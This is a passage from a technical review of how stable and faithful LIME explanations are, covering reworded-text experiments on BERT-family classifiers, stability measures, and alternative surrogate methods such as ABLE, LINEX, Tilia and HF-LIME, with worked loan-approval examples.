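For text, Burger and colleagues replaced a few words with similar ones and kept only versions with the same predicted class and a similar meaning. They chose the replacements to change LIME's explanation as much as possible, so their results describe a near-worst case. In one description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking of words, although the predicted illness stayed the same.

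They tested three transformers (DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) on film reviews averaging 230 tokens, symptom descriptions averaging 29, and short texts labelled for gender bias averaging 11. A token is a word or part of a word. To compare two ranked lists of words, they used rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k\ge1} p^{\,k-1} A_k$$

Here $A_k$ is the share of words that the two lists have in common in their first $k$ places, and $p$ is between 0 and 1. A low $p$ puts most of the weight on the top few words. If the top two words swap places and nothing else changes, the overlap is $p$, but the Jaccard index for the top five words is still 1. For film reviews, Burger and colleagues set $p$ so that 90% of the weight fell on the top five words.

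They also report a simpler measure, the share of the top words that stay on the list. In the table, the number before each arrow is for LIME on the unchanged text, and the number after it is for the reworded text.

| Texts and list length | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, top 5 | 0.83 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.72 | 0.82 → 0.72 |
| Symptoms, top 3 | 0.88 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.74 | 0.76 → 0.67 |
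| Gender bias, top 2 | 0.89 → 0.71 | 0.87 → 0.71 | 0.93 → 0.78 |

For DistilBERT on film reviews, 17% of the top words dropped out when the text was unchanged and 25% dropped out after the rewording, so LIME's own variation is equivalent to about two thirds of the total. This share ranges from 61% to 68% for film reviews, 44% to 73% for symptoms and 32% to 45% for the gender-bias texts. These shares are rough because the two effects may not simply add up.

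Random replacements had a much smaller effect on long texts. In film reviews, 78% to 84% of the top words remained, compared with 82% to 83% after rerunning LIME on the unchanged text. Ordinary rewording of a long review may therefore change the list of top words little more than rerunning LIME does. In the gender-bias texts, where a single word is a larger part of the input, random replacements reduced the share of top words that remained from 87–93% to 72–79%.

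The worst-case rewordings are also not perfectly natural. Their average similarity in meaning to the originals was between 0.88 and 0.91, where identical texts score 1. For the film reviews used with DistilBERT, perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, rose from 33 to 67. Some of the change in the explanation could therefore reflect the classifier's response to odd wording. Burger and colleagues checked that the predicted class stayed the same, but did not determine how much the classifier contributes to the instability.

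### Should a stable explanation always be the goal?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons for wanting stable explanations. An explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near it, and a user who applies the surrogate model to nearby inputs needs it to remain valid there. Both reasons depend on the black box behaving much the same throughout the neighbourhood.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object to this assumption. They argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes, so a measure that considers only the distance between inputs can penalise a faithful explanation. One of the measures they propose instead divides by the change in the model's output:

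$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\bigl(\|h(x)-h(x')\|,\; \varepsilon_{\min}\bigr)}$$

ROS stands for relative output stability. The division inside the numerator is separate for each feature, so it gives the percentage change in each coefficient. In the denominator, $h$ is the model's output, such as the log-odds, before conversion to a probability, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high ROS means the explanation is unstable. Another version divides by the change in the model's internal representation, which a user of a black box cannot see.

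In a test of LIME and six other methods on 100 rows from each of three tables, with 50 slightly altered copies of each row, no method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the stability measures based on the model's outputs and internal representations.

Their objection is correct, but the change in output is a poor measure of the change in the model's behaviour. The model gave Ann and Ben the same output and approved both their loans, but Ann's approval was more sensitive to a drop in income and Ben's to a drop in savings. ROS would divide the difference between their explanations by a number close to zero, and so rate even a faithful explainer as highly unstable. A better comparison would use the effects of particular edits, such as how far the probability of approval falls when each applicant's income drops by the same amount.

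The same problem affects one of Văduva and colleagues' findings. They compared the SHAP-based scores of individual rows with the stability of the predicted probability under the same noise. The rank correlation was 0.72 for random forests and between 0.33 and 0.44 for the boosted models. They conclude that 80% to 89% of the variation in the boosted models' scores is independent of prediction stability and specific to the explanations. The independence follows from their figures, but the variation may not be specific to the explanations, because a feature's effect can change while the probability stays the same.

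Văduva and colleagues add that a manager will distrust inconsistent explanations whatever the cause. However, the remedy depends on the cause. More samples can reduce LIME's noise, but if the model really treats two similar customers differently, the manager needs to know that and may want a different model.

Leaving the input unchanged also avoids the dispute. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run each explainer 50 times on the same row and count how many of the top features have clearly separate scores. For random forests on four data sets, SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's on 74% to 100% of the rows. Any disagreement between these runs must come from the explainer, but the test cannot show whether an explanation also holds for nearby rows.

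An explanation method can also be accurate without being stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to provide correct explanations for comparison. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the three but gave the most accurate explanations.

### Two applicants on either side of 0.5

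A logistic regression might give approval probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to two applicants who earn 50,100 and 49,900 and are otherwise identical. The bank's decisions differ, but the 0.5 threshold doesn't affect the probabilities, and the model treats the applicants almost identically. The effect of a small change in any feature is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.2499 for both. If LIME explains the probability of approval in both cases and the coefficients differ noticeably, the likely cause is sampling noise or a bin edge between the two incomes, rather than the model's behaviour.

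Now suppose that the bank's model uses different rules for incomes above and below 50,000. Above 50,000, the probability of approval is 0.55 with a guarantor and 0.15 without one. Below it, the probability is 0.45 with a permanent job contract and 0.05 without one. Both applicants have a guarantor and a permanent contract. The table compares the real effects of these two features with the coefficients LIME would give them if it used unlimited samples.

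| | Income 50,100 | Income 49,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Same, without the guarantor | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Same, without the contract | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| LIME's coefficient, guarantor | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| LIME's coefficient, contract | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| Surrogate's estimate | 0.52 | 0.52 |

(The calculation uses the default kernel width and income bins with edges at 30, 45 and 60 thousand, and assumes that incomes are spread evenly within each bin. Half of the training rows have a guarantor and half have a permanent contract.)

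The applicants' incomes differ by only 200, but an explanation of what each result depends on should change completely. LIME's explanation stays the same because both incomes fall in the same bin. For the applicant with an income of 50,100, it ranks the contract first even though the model's probability doesn't depend on the contract. The surrogate's estimate is within 0.07 of the model's output for both applicants, so it gives little sign of the problem. The weighted $R^2$ of about 0.48 is a clearer sign.

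The stability measures fail on this pair. If income has a standard deviation of 22,000, the local Lipschitz ratio is 0 for LIME's explanation and about 62 for an explanation that lists the real effects. The measures from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues exclude the pair because they compare only inputs with the same predicted class.

The change of rules at 50,000 doesn't depend on the decision boundary either. If every probability in the example were 0.10 higher, the model would approve both applicants, and the correct explanations would still be different. A user therefore can't tell from the decisions alone whether the explanations should differ. If the model has only a few features, the user can check by changing each one in turn for both applicants and comparing the effects.

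### Is input stability worse near the boundary?

Few studies, if any, measure how LIME's stability under small input changes varies with the instance's distance from the decision boundary. The claim that small edits change the explanation most near the boundary is based largely on theory, small examples and measurements of other kinds of instability.

*Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* comes fairly close to testing whether LIME is less stable near the decision boundary. It plots LIME's stability against the predicted probability for one data set, but links the differences in stability to the number of features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* sorts its results by probability, but it compares repeated SHAP runs on the same input, so it doesn't test LIME or the effect of changing the input.

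*Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) calculated the uncertainty of LIME's feature rankings for 1,000 instances from a diabetes data set and 1,000 from a synthetic one. In both data sets, the distribution of uncertainties had two peaks, one near zero and one higher, so the average does not describe a typical instance. The study also found that the nearest point on the decision boundary has the most influence on LIME's explanation. This is some reason to expect the boundary to affect stability, but a strong influence on the coefficients need not make them unstable, because two neighbouring instances may share almost the same nearest point.

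The theory concerns the model's steepness more than its predicted probability. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove that several explainers, including SHAP, are guaranteed some stability to input changes when the model is locally smooth. Like the bound from Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, this guarantee is weaker where the model is steep, but a weaker guarantee does not prove that explanations there are unstable.

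LIME's explanations of a smooth model can be most stable at the decision boundary. Suppose a logistic regression has learned a weight of 1 for a feature, and LIME's neighbourhood is so narrow that its coefficient for that feature equals the slope of the predicted probability $p$, which is $p(1-p)$. An edit then raises the log-odds by 0.1.

| Probability before the edit | Coefficient before | Coefficient after | Change | Relative change |
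|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2494 | −0.0006 | −0.2% |
| 0.79 | 0.1659 | 0.1563 | −0.0096 | −5.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0090 | −0.0009 | −9.3% |

The coefficient changes least at the boundary by either measure. The relative change is largest at 0.99, so a percentage-based measure such as ROS can make confident predictions look unstable.

A direct test would group instances by predicted probability and make edits of the same size in every group. It would run LIME several times on each version to subtract the sampling noise, and measure the real effect of changing each feature before and after the edit. If LIME's coefficients changed more than those effects did for predictions near 0.5, and the gap was smaller elsewhere, that would be good evidence that LIME is less stable near decision boundaries.

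## Can a different neighbourhood or surrogate describe the boundary better?

LIME can miss a nearby decision boundary because its samples fall in the wrong place, or because a linear surrogate cannot fit the boundary's shape. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, take this distinction from Knab and colleagues' survey and stress that better samples alone cannot fix the second problem. Researchers have tried moving the samples to the boundary, keeping only the effects that several neighbourhoods support, and replacing the linear surrogate with a more flexible one.

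### Sampling at the boundary

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, which showed LIME's lines missing the nearest part of the boundary, also proposes a remedy, sometimes called LS-LIME. This method looks for the point nearest the instance where the predicted class changes, samples perturbations around that point instead of around the instance, and fits the surrogate to those samples.

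Fitting the surrogate around the nearest boundary point changes what the explanation describes. Suppose a bank's model gives everyone who earns less than 50,000 an approval probability of 0.10. For everyone else, the probability is 0.95 with savings of at least 10,000 and 0.85 with less. An applicant earns 90,000 and has savings of 11,000. In a narrow neighbourhood around this applicant, only savings affect the probability, so LIME without bins gives income a coefficient of zero. The nearest point on the boundary has an income of 50,000 and the same savings. A surrogate fitted to the predicted classes of samples around that point gives all the weight to income and none to savings.

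Both explanations are correct. LIME's describes how the score varies around the applicant, which is what an analyst needs to understand why the score is 0.95 and not 0.85. The other describes what separates the two classes nearby, which is what an applicant needs to find out what could lose them the loan. The two neighbourhoods almost coincide for a borderline applicant, so moving the samples makes the most difference for confident predictions.

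The nearest boundary point also depends on how the analyst scales the columns, and sampling around it may miss other parts of the boundary. Ann's income is 0.2 standard deviations above the bank's income cut-off and her savings are 0.4 above the savings cut-off, so her nearest boundary point is on the income cut-off. Samples drawn tightly around that point would show only the effect of income, although she could also lose the loan if her savings fell.

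### Pairs of points across the boundary

*ABLE* fits its local model to pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary:

1. It adds small random noise to the instance 150 times and keeps every copy within a distance of 0.2 on standardised columns.
2. From each copy, it runs an adversarial attack, which searches for the smallest change that switches the predicted class. The attack ends just across the boundary.
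3. From there, a second attack looks for the smallest change that switches the class back, which gives a point on the original side.
4. It fits a logistic regression to the classes of the 300 resulting points and reads the explanation from the coefficients.

Each copy has its own attack, so the pairs can reach more than one part of the boundary. Nearly all of Ann's copies lie exactly 0.2 away from her. An attack that found the smallest straight-line change would cross the income cut-off for about three quarters of them and the savings cut-off for the rest, so both features would appear in her explanation.

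The coefficients describe the direction of the boundary better than the strength of an effect. If a straight line separates the pairs perfectly, a logistic regression without a penalty has no finite best fit, because a steeper curve always fits better. Adding a penalty makes the fit finite, but the size of each coefficient then depends on the penalty, and only the ratios between coefficients are informative.

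The experiments used three types of neural network on each of six standard tabular datasets, including data on credit default, income and breast cancer, with 100 test rows per dataset and ten random seeds. The researchers measured fidelity with $R^2$. To measure stability, they added a little noise to each row and used the Jaccard index to compare the top five features before and after. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations of dataset and network for LIME and for ABLE with four attacks.

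| Method | Fidelity | Stability | Needs the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | no |
| ABLE, PGD attack | 0.906 | 0.915 | yes |
| ABLE, DeepFool variant | 0.898 | 0.928 | yes |
| ABLE, FGSM attack | 0.880 | 0.932 | yes |
| ABLE, HopSkipJump attack | 0.831 | 0.901 | no |

Only the last version treats the classifier as a black box, as LIME does. It had higher fidelity than LIME in 16 of the 18 combinations but was more stable in only nine. Its average stability was higher only because of one combination, a neural network trained on forest-cover data, where it scored 0.952 and LIME scored 0.311. LIME was slightly more stable on average across the other 17 (0.911 against 0.898). This version also took two to four seconds per explanation, while LIME took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

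Categorical features are another difficulty because the experiments turn each category into a number, such as 3 for one mushroom colour and 4 for another. An attack can then stop at 3.4, which matches no colour, so part of the boundary it finds may lie where no real row could be. *ABLE* leaves text to future work and reports no results by distance from the boundary.

### Fidelity depends on where one measures it

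ABLE's advantage in fidelity is hard to interpret, because the researchers scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test points lie within 0.2 of the instance. In a table with 30 columns, each column then typically changes by only 0.04 standard deviations, and most smooth networks are close to linear over such a short distance. LIME's test points are spread much more widely.

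The one-feature model from earlier, which outputs 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere, shows how much this can matter. The table compares two linear surrogates for the instance at 0.9, one fitted to samples with a width of 0.2 and the other to samples with a width of 2. It gives each surrogate's $R^2$ on both sets of samples.

| Surrogate | $R^2$ on the narrow samples | $R^2$ on the wide samples |
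|---|---|---|
| Fitted at width 0.2 | 0.58 | −51 |
| Fitted at width 2 | −0.50 | 0.09 |

Each surrogate fits its own samples better than the other surrogate does, but predicts the other's samples worse than a constant guess would. Someone who scored each surrogate only on its own samples would get 0.58 against 0.09 and might conclude that the narrow one was better overall.

An $R^2$ around the instance also does not test what ABLE is designed to do. A direct test would draw new points close to the boundary and check how often the local model predicts the same class as the black box.

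### Effects that several neighbourhoods support

Dhurandhar and colleagues keep the samples around the instance but fit them in several groups, which they call environments. Their method, LINEX (Locally Invariant Explanations), gives each environment its own linear model and uses the sum of these models as the explanation. LINEX updates the models in turn, adjusting each model's coefficients so that the sum fits that environment's samples as well as possible, while keeping every coefficient between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. It stops when none of the models change.

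Suppose there are two environments, one feature, and a limit of 0.5. An ordinary fit would give a coefficient of 0.30 in environment A and 0.10 in environment B.

| Turn | A's coefficient | B's coefficient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.50 (at the limit) | −0.40 | 0.10 |

A's coefficient would have to be 0.70 to bring the sum back to 0.30, but it has reached the limit, so the sum stays at 0.10. If B's ordinary coefficient were −0.10, A would end at 0.50 and B at −0.50, and the feature would get zero. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, with two environments, LINEX returns the smaller coefficient if the signs agree and zero if they differ, provided that the features are independent and a second limit, on the total size of the coefficients, does not interfere. With an odd number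 of environments, LINEX returns the median.

This explains why LINEX gives small, steady coefficients near a steep boundary. In the one-feature model, the slope at 0.9 fell from −1.76 to −0.07 as the width grew from 0.2 to 2. With one environment of each width, LINEX would return −0.07. For the function with a peak, LIME's coefficient of $x$ changed sign with the width, while LINEX returned exactly zero for $x$ and 0.093 for $y$.

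Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that such caution suits people who will act on an explanation, because it discourages them from relying on a feature whose effect changes abruptly. But the abrupt change may be what a borderline applicant most needs to know about. At 0.9, a small move to the right changes the prediction, and a slope of −0.07 barely reflects this.

Their error analysis contains examples of this loss. They took six images of clothes that appeared close to a class boundary and blanked out the 15% of pixels that each method ranked highest. With MeLIME, a variant of LIME that generates realistic samples, the predicted class changed in all six, for example from "dress" to "trouser". With LINEX on the same kind of samples, it changed in none. They describe such cases as rare, since LINEX's pixels affected the predictions more than MeLIME's did on average over a larger set of images.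 That average does not separate images near a boundary from the others, so it doesn't show how often LINEX fails near one.

The main experiments used two tabular datasets, two image datasets and 10,662 sentences from film reviews. Dhurandhar and colleagues measured infidelity, the average gap between the surrogate's prediction and the black box's, and coefficient inconsistency, the average difference between the coefficients of neighbouring instances. For a random forest on the iris flower data, infidelity was 0.015 for LIME and 0.013 for LINEX, while inconsistency was 0.319 for LIME and 0.044 for LINEX. Averaging LIME's coefficients over the same two environments reduced inconsistency to 0.143.

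The drop in inconsistency is large, but the test favours LINEX in two ways. The measure does not adjust for coefficient size, so halving every coefficient would halve the inconsistency, and LINEX tends to choose the smaller coefficient. The iris explanations also used only 10 perturbed samples each. The package's default of 5,000 would reduce LIME's sampling noise by a factor of about 22.

The two environments in these experiments were random resamples of one neighbourhood, so they differed mainly because of sampling noise. With thousands of samples they would be nearly the same, and LINEX would give almost the same coefficients as LIME, including the large ones near a boundary. LINEX would shrink these coefficients only if the environments really differed, as in the example with neighbourhood widths of 0.2 and 2.

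The black box for the film reviews was a naive Bayes classifier with 75% accuracy. LINEX's infidelity was 0.069 and LIME's was 0.079, a difference much smaller than the standard errors, which exceeded 0.03. When LINEX and MeLIME both replaced words with similar ones instead of using LIME's samples, LINEX fitted the explained sentences worse (0.053 against 0.029) but predicted the black box's output on neighbouring sentences slightly better.

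Dhurandhar and colleagues also applied LINEX to a financial institution's fraud model, and experts there said the explanations made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. This is encouraging for users, but it measures how well the explanations matched the experts' expectations rather than how well they matched the model.

### A tree for "not" and "bad"

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Tilia*, keep LIME's samples and replace the linear surrogate with a regression tree. Its prediction is constant within each final group of samples, or leaf:

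$$g(z) = \sum_{j} c_j\,\mathbf{1}[z \in R_j]$$

Here $R_j$ is the set of samples in leaf $j$, and $c_j$ is the leaf's prediction. Tilia chooses a tree depth between 2 and 10 by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a tree on samples held back from its training.

A tree of depth two can express the rule in "This is not bad." exactly. For the classifier in the earlier worked example, its leaves are:

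| Split on "not" | Split on "bad" | Leaf's prediction | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| present | absent | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| absent | present | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| absent | absent | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tree's $R^2$ is 1, compared with about 0.53 for the linear surrogate at the default kernel width. The usual training procedure, which chooses the best single split at each step, would find this tree. Splitting on "not" first removes about 39% of the weighted variance in the outputs, more than splitting on any other word would, and splitting both branches on "bad" removes the rest. The user can read the effect of "bad" with and without "not" from the leaves.

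Trees, by contrast, are poor at approximating a sum of many small effects. Suppose a review has 20 distinct words and each adds the same amount to the probability. A linear surrogate fits this classifier perfectly with 20 equal coefficients. A tree of depth two tests at most two words on the way to any leaf, so if all perturbed copies count equally, its $R^2$ cannot exceed about 0.51. Even at depth ten, with up to 1,024 leaves, the maximum is about 0.91. A tree is therefore better suited to a review whose rating depends on one negated phrase than to a long review in which many words each contribute a little.

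Tilia's charts also omit much of what the tree contains. They show each feature's importance, which is the share of the variance that its splits remove. In the example, "not" gets 0.39 and "bad" 0.61, but these numbers don't show that the words work as a pair. Importance also has no sign, so Li and colleagues assign one, positive for the predicted class and negative for the other classes. If the tree used "slow" and "superb" in "The film is slow but the cast is superb.", both would then appear as evidence for a positive rating. A user has to read the tree itself to see the rule or the direction of an effect.

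Li and colleagues tested Tilia, which replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a decision tree, on random forests trained on eight tables, explaining up to 30 rows per table. The tree raised the $R^2$ for every table and class, by 0.32 on average. The largest increase was from 0.17 to 0.99, for one species of iris. Stability improved less. They ran each method five times and calculated the Jaccard distance between the results, which is 0 when the explanations are identical. The tree did better than LIME in 11 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of only 0.02. On the ionosphere data, the distance rose from 0.28 with LIME to 0.41 with the tree.

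They also write that Tilia achieves the highest fidelity in all 21 cases, but their results do not support this. On the diabetes data, LIME with a tree scored 0.80, while CALIME, which samples according to estimated causal relations between the columns, scored 0.94 with its usual linear surrogate.

The text test is a version of the 2016 experiment on book reviews. It measured recall of the ten most important words for two classifiers, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Tilia's $R^2$ was above 0.99 for both, whereas LIME's was about 0.92 for the logistic regression and between 0.49 and 0.61 for the tree. Despite this much worse fit to the tree, plain LIME's best recall for it was 96.7%, equal to the best Tilia reached when it combined the results of ten runs. Better fidelity may matter more for estimating effect sizes and for pairs of words than for listing the important words. Neither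 this test nor the others measured negation.

### Softer trees and bent lines

A tree's predictions jump at every split. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* smooths the jumps with NDT-LIME, which fits an ordinary tree to LIME's weighted samples, then converts it into a small neural network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. The network replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition, $\tanh(\gamma(x - t))$, where $t$ is the split point and a larger $\gamma$ makes the transition sharper. Further training adjusts the splits and leaves to reduce the weighted squared error.

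The paper argues that this keeps the tree readable, because a user can still follow the path from the root to a leaf. At $\gamma = 1$, the setting in its experiments, that path would be misleading. An ordinary split, written in the same form, gives +1 to any value above $t$. The soft split gives 0.76 to a value one unit above $t$ and only 0.10 to a value 0.1 above, so many leaves contribute to the prediction at once and a rule such as "income above 50,000" no longer describes what the surrogate calculates.

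The test used eight tables and a neural network with four hidden layers as the black box. Stability was the average cosine similarity between explanations of one row from repeated runs, and "regularity" was the same measure between a row and its two nearest neighbours. These are some of the results:

| Data | Fidelity, linear → NDT | Stability, linear → NDT | Regularity, linear → NDT |
|---|---|---|---|
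| California house prices | 0.297 → 0.960 | 0.999 → 0.973 | 0.834 → 0.794 |
| Breast cancer | 0.527 → 0.785 | 0.997 → 0.991 | 0.812 → 0.915 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 → 0.577 | 0.980 → 0.816 | 0.654 → 0.563 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 → 0.713 | 0.998 → 0.990 | 0.976 → 0.893 |

Fidelity rose on seven of the eight tables, and its average went from 0.51 to 0.75. The linear surrogate was more stable on all eight, though usually only slightly. Regularity improved on four tables and worsened on the other four. The paper suggests that a little instability may help, because more varied explanations raise the chance of finding an insightful one. This is a weak defence, because a user who sees one explanation cannot tell whether it is the insightful one.

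It also proves that the explanation changes continuously with the input, but only within a single fitted surrogate. Two neighbouring applicants get separate surrogates, each with its own samples and initial tree. The proof does not limit the difference between these surrogates, so the explanation could still jump from one applicant to the other.

Shrestha and colleagues change both the samples and the surrogate. Their method, HF-LIME, generates each sample by drawing a random direction and then a distance from the instance, with distances distributed according to the kernel's weighting. It then fits a MARS model (multivariate adaptive regression splines), which is a sum of hinge functions such as $\max(0, x - t)$, which is zero below $t$ and rises linearly above it. The hinges let the surrogate bend, and products of hinges can represent interactions.

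Two hinges can approximate the bank's cut-off at an income of 50,000. With income $x$ in thousands,

$$g(x) = 0.5\max(0, x-49) - 0.5\max(0, x-51)$$

is 0 up to 49, rises to 1 at 51 and stays there. Reducing the curve to one number per feature is harder. HF-LIME takes each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and combines the contributions that belong to the same feature. If it adds them, income gets $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, even for an applicant at exactly 50, where the curve is steepest. A plot of the curve would avoid this, but it is no longer a bar chart.

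Shrestha and colleagues tested naive Bayes, random forests and neural networks on five tabular datasets at six kernel widths. Unlike the *ABLE* comparison, theirs scored all the methods on samples from the same distribution, with 50,000 samples per explanation. The measure was root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. They also included LEMON, which uses the same kind of sampling as HF-LIME but keeps a linear surrogate.

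| Black box, data and width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, diabetes, 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Naive Bayes, diabetes, 1.0 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| Neural network, wine, 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Random forest, wine, LIME's default | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |

On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME's error was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. In these tests, changing the sampling accounted for most of the improvement in fidelity, and the flexible surrogate added a smaller but clear gain.

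However, a surrogate can have a low RMSE without being useful. The RMSE is low wherever the black box's output hardly varies, which is often the case in a narrow neighbourhood far from the boundary. If the probabilities there have a standard deviation of 0.01, even a surrogate that always predicts their mean has an RMSE of 0.01.

### Do the studies agree?

| Method | Black boxes and data | Text | Results near a boundary |
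|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE | Three types of neural network, six tables | No | None by distance |
| LINEX | Five models on tables, images and text | Film-review sentences | A synthetic example and six images |
| Tilia | Random forests on eight tables, two simple classifiers on text | Book reviews | None |
| NDT-LIME | Neural networks, eight tables | No | Plots for one wine, using two features |
| HF-LIME | Three types of classifier, five tables | No | None by distance |

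The developers of each method produced the results in this section, using measures they chose. The studies include competing methods as baselines, which allows a rough check, but the baselines' results differ greatly between studies. In *ABLE*, GLIME, which changes how LIME draws its samples, has the same average fidelity as LIME, 0.502. In the neural-tree paper, GLIME fits better than LIME on all eight tables, with an average of 0.66 against 0.51, and beats NDT-LIME on two of them.

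DLIME is an even clearer case because it has no random sampling. The neural-tree paper reports a stability of 1.000 for it on every table, but Li and colleagues report Jaccard distances between 0.51 and 0.69, which would make it one of the least stable methods in their test. A deterministic method can only produce such distances if something else differs between runs, such as the black box or the data. In one preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues stopped fixing the black box's random seed, and a retrained forest can change any explanation.

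Some disagreement may come from different versions of a method. The neural-tree paper describes "sLIME" as adjusting the kernel width, but it cites Zhou, Hooker and Wang, whose S-LIME adjusts the number of samples. The paper also lists the datasets used for ten earlier variants and finds little overlap.

These differences make it unsafe to rank the methods by combining numbers from several papers. A user can compare two methods on a particular prediction by testing both on the same fresh set of samples. Those samples should surround the applicant if the user wants to know how the classifier's score varies nearby. If the user wants to know what separates approval from refusal, the samples should lie close to the boundary, and the test should count how often each local model predicts the same class as the classifier.
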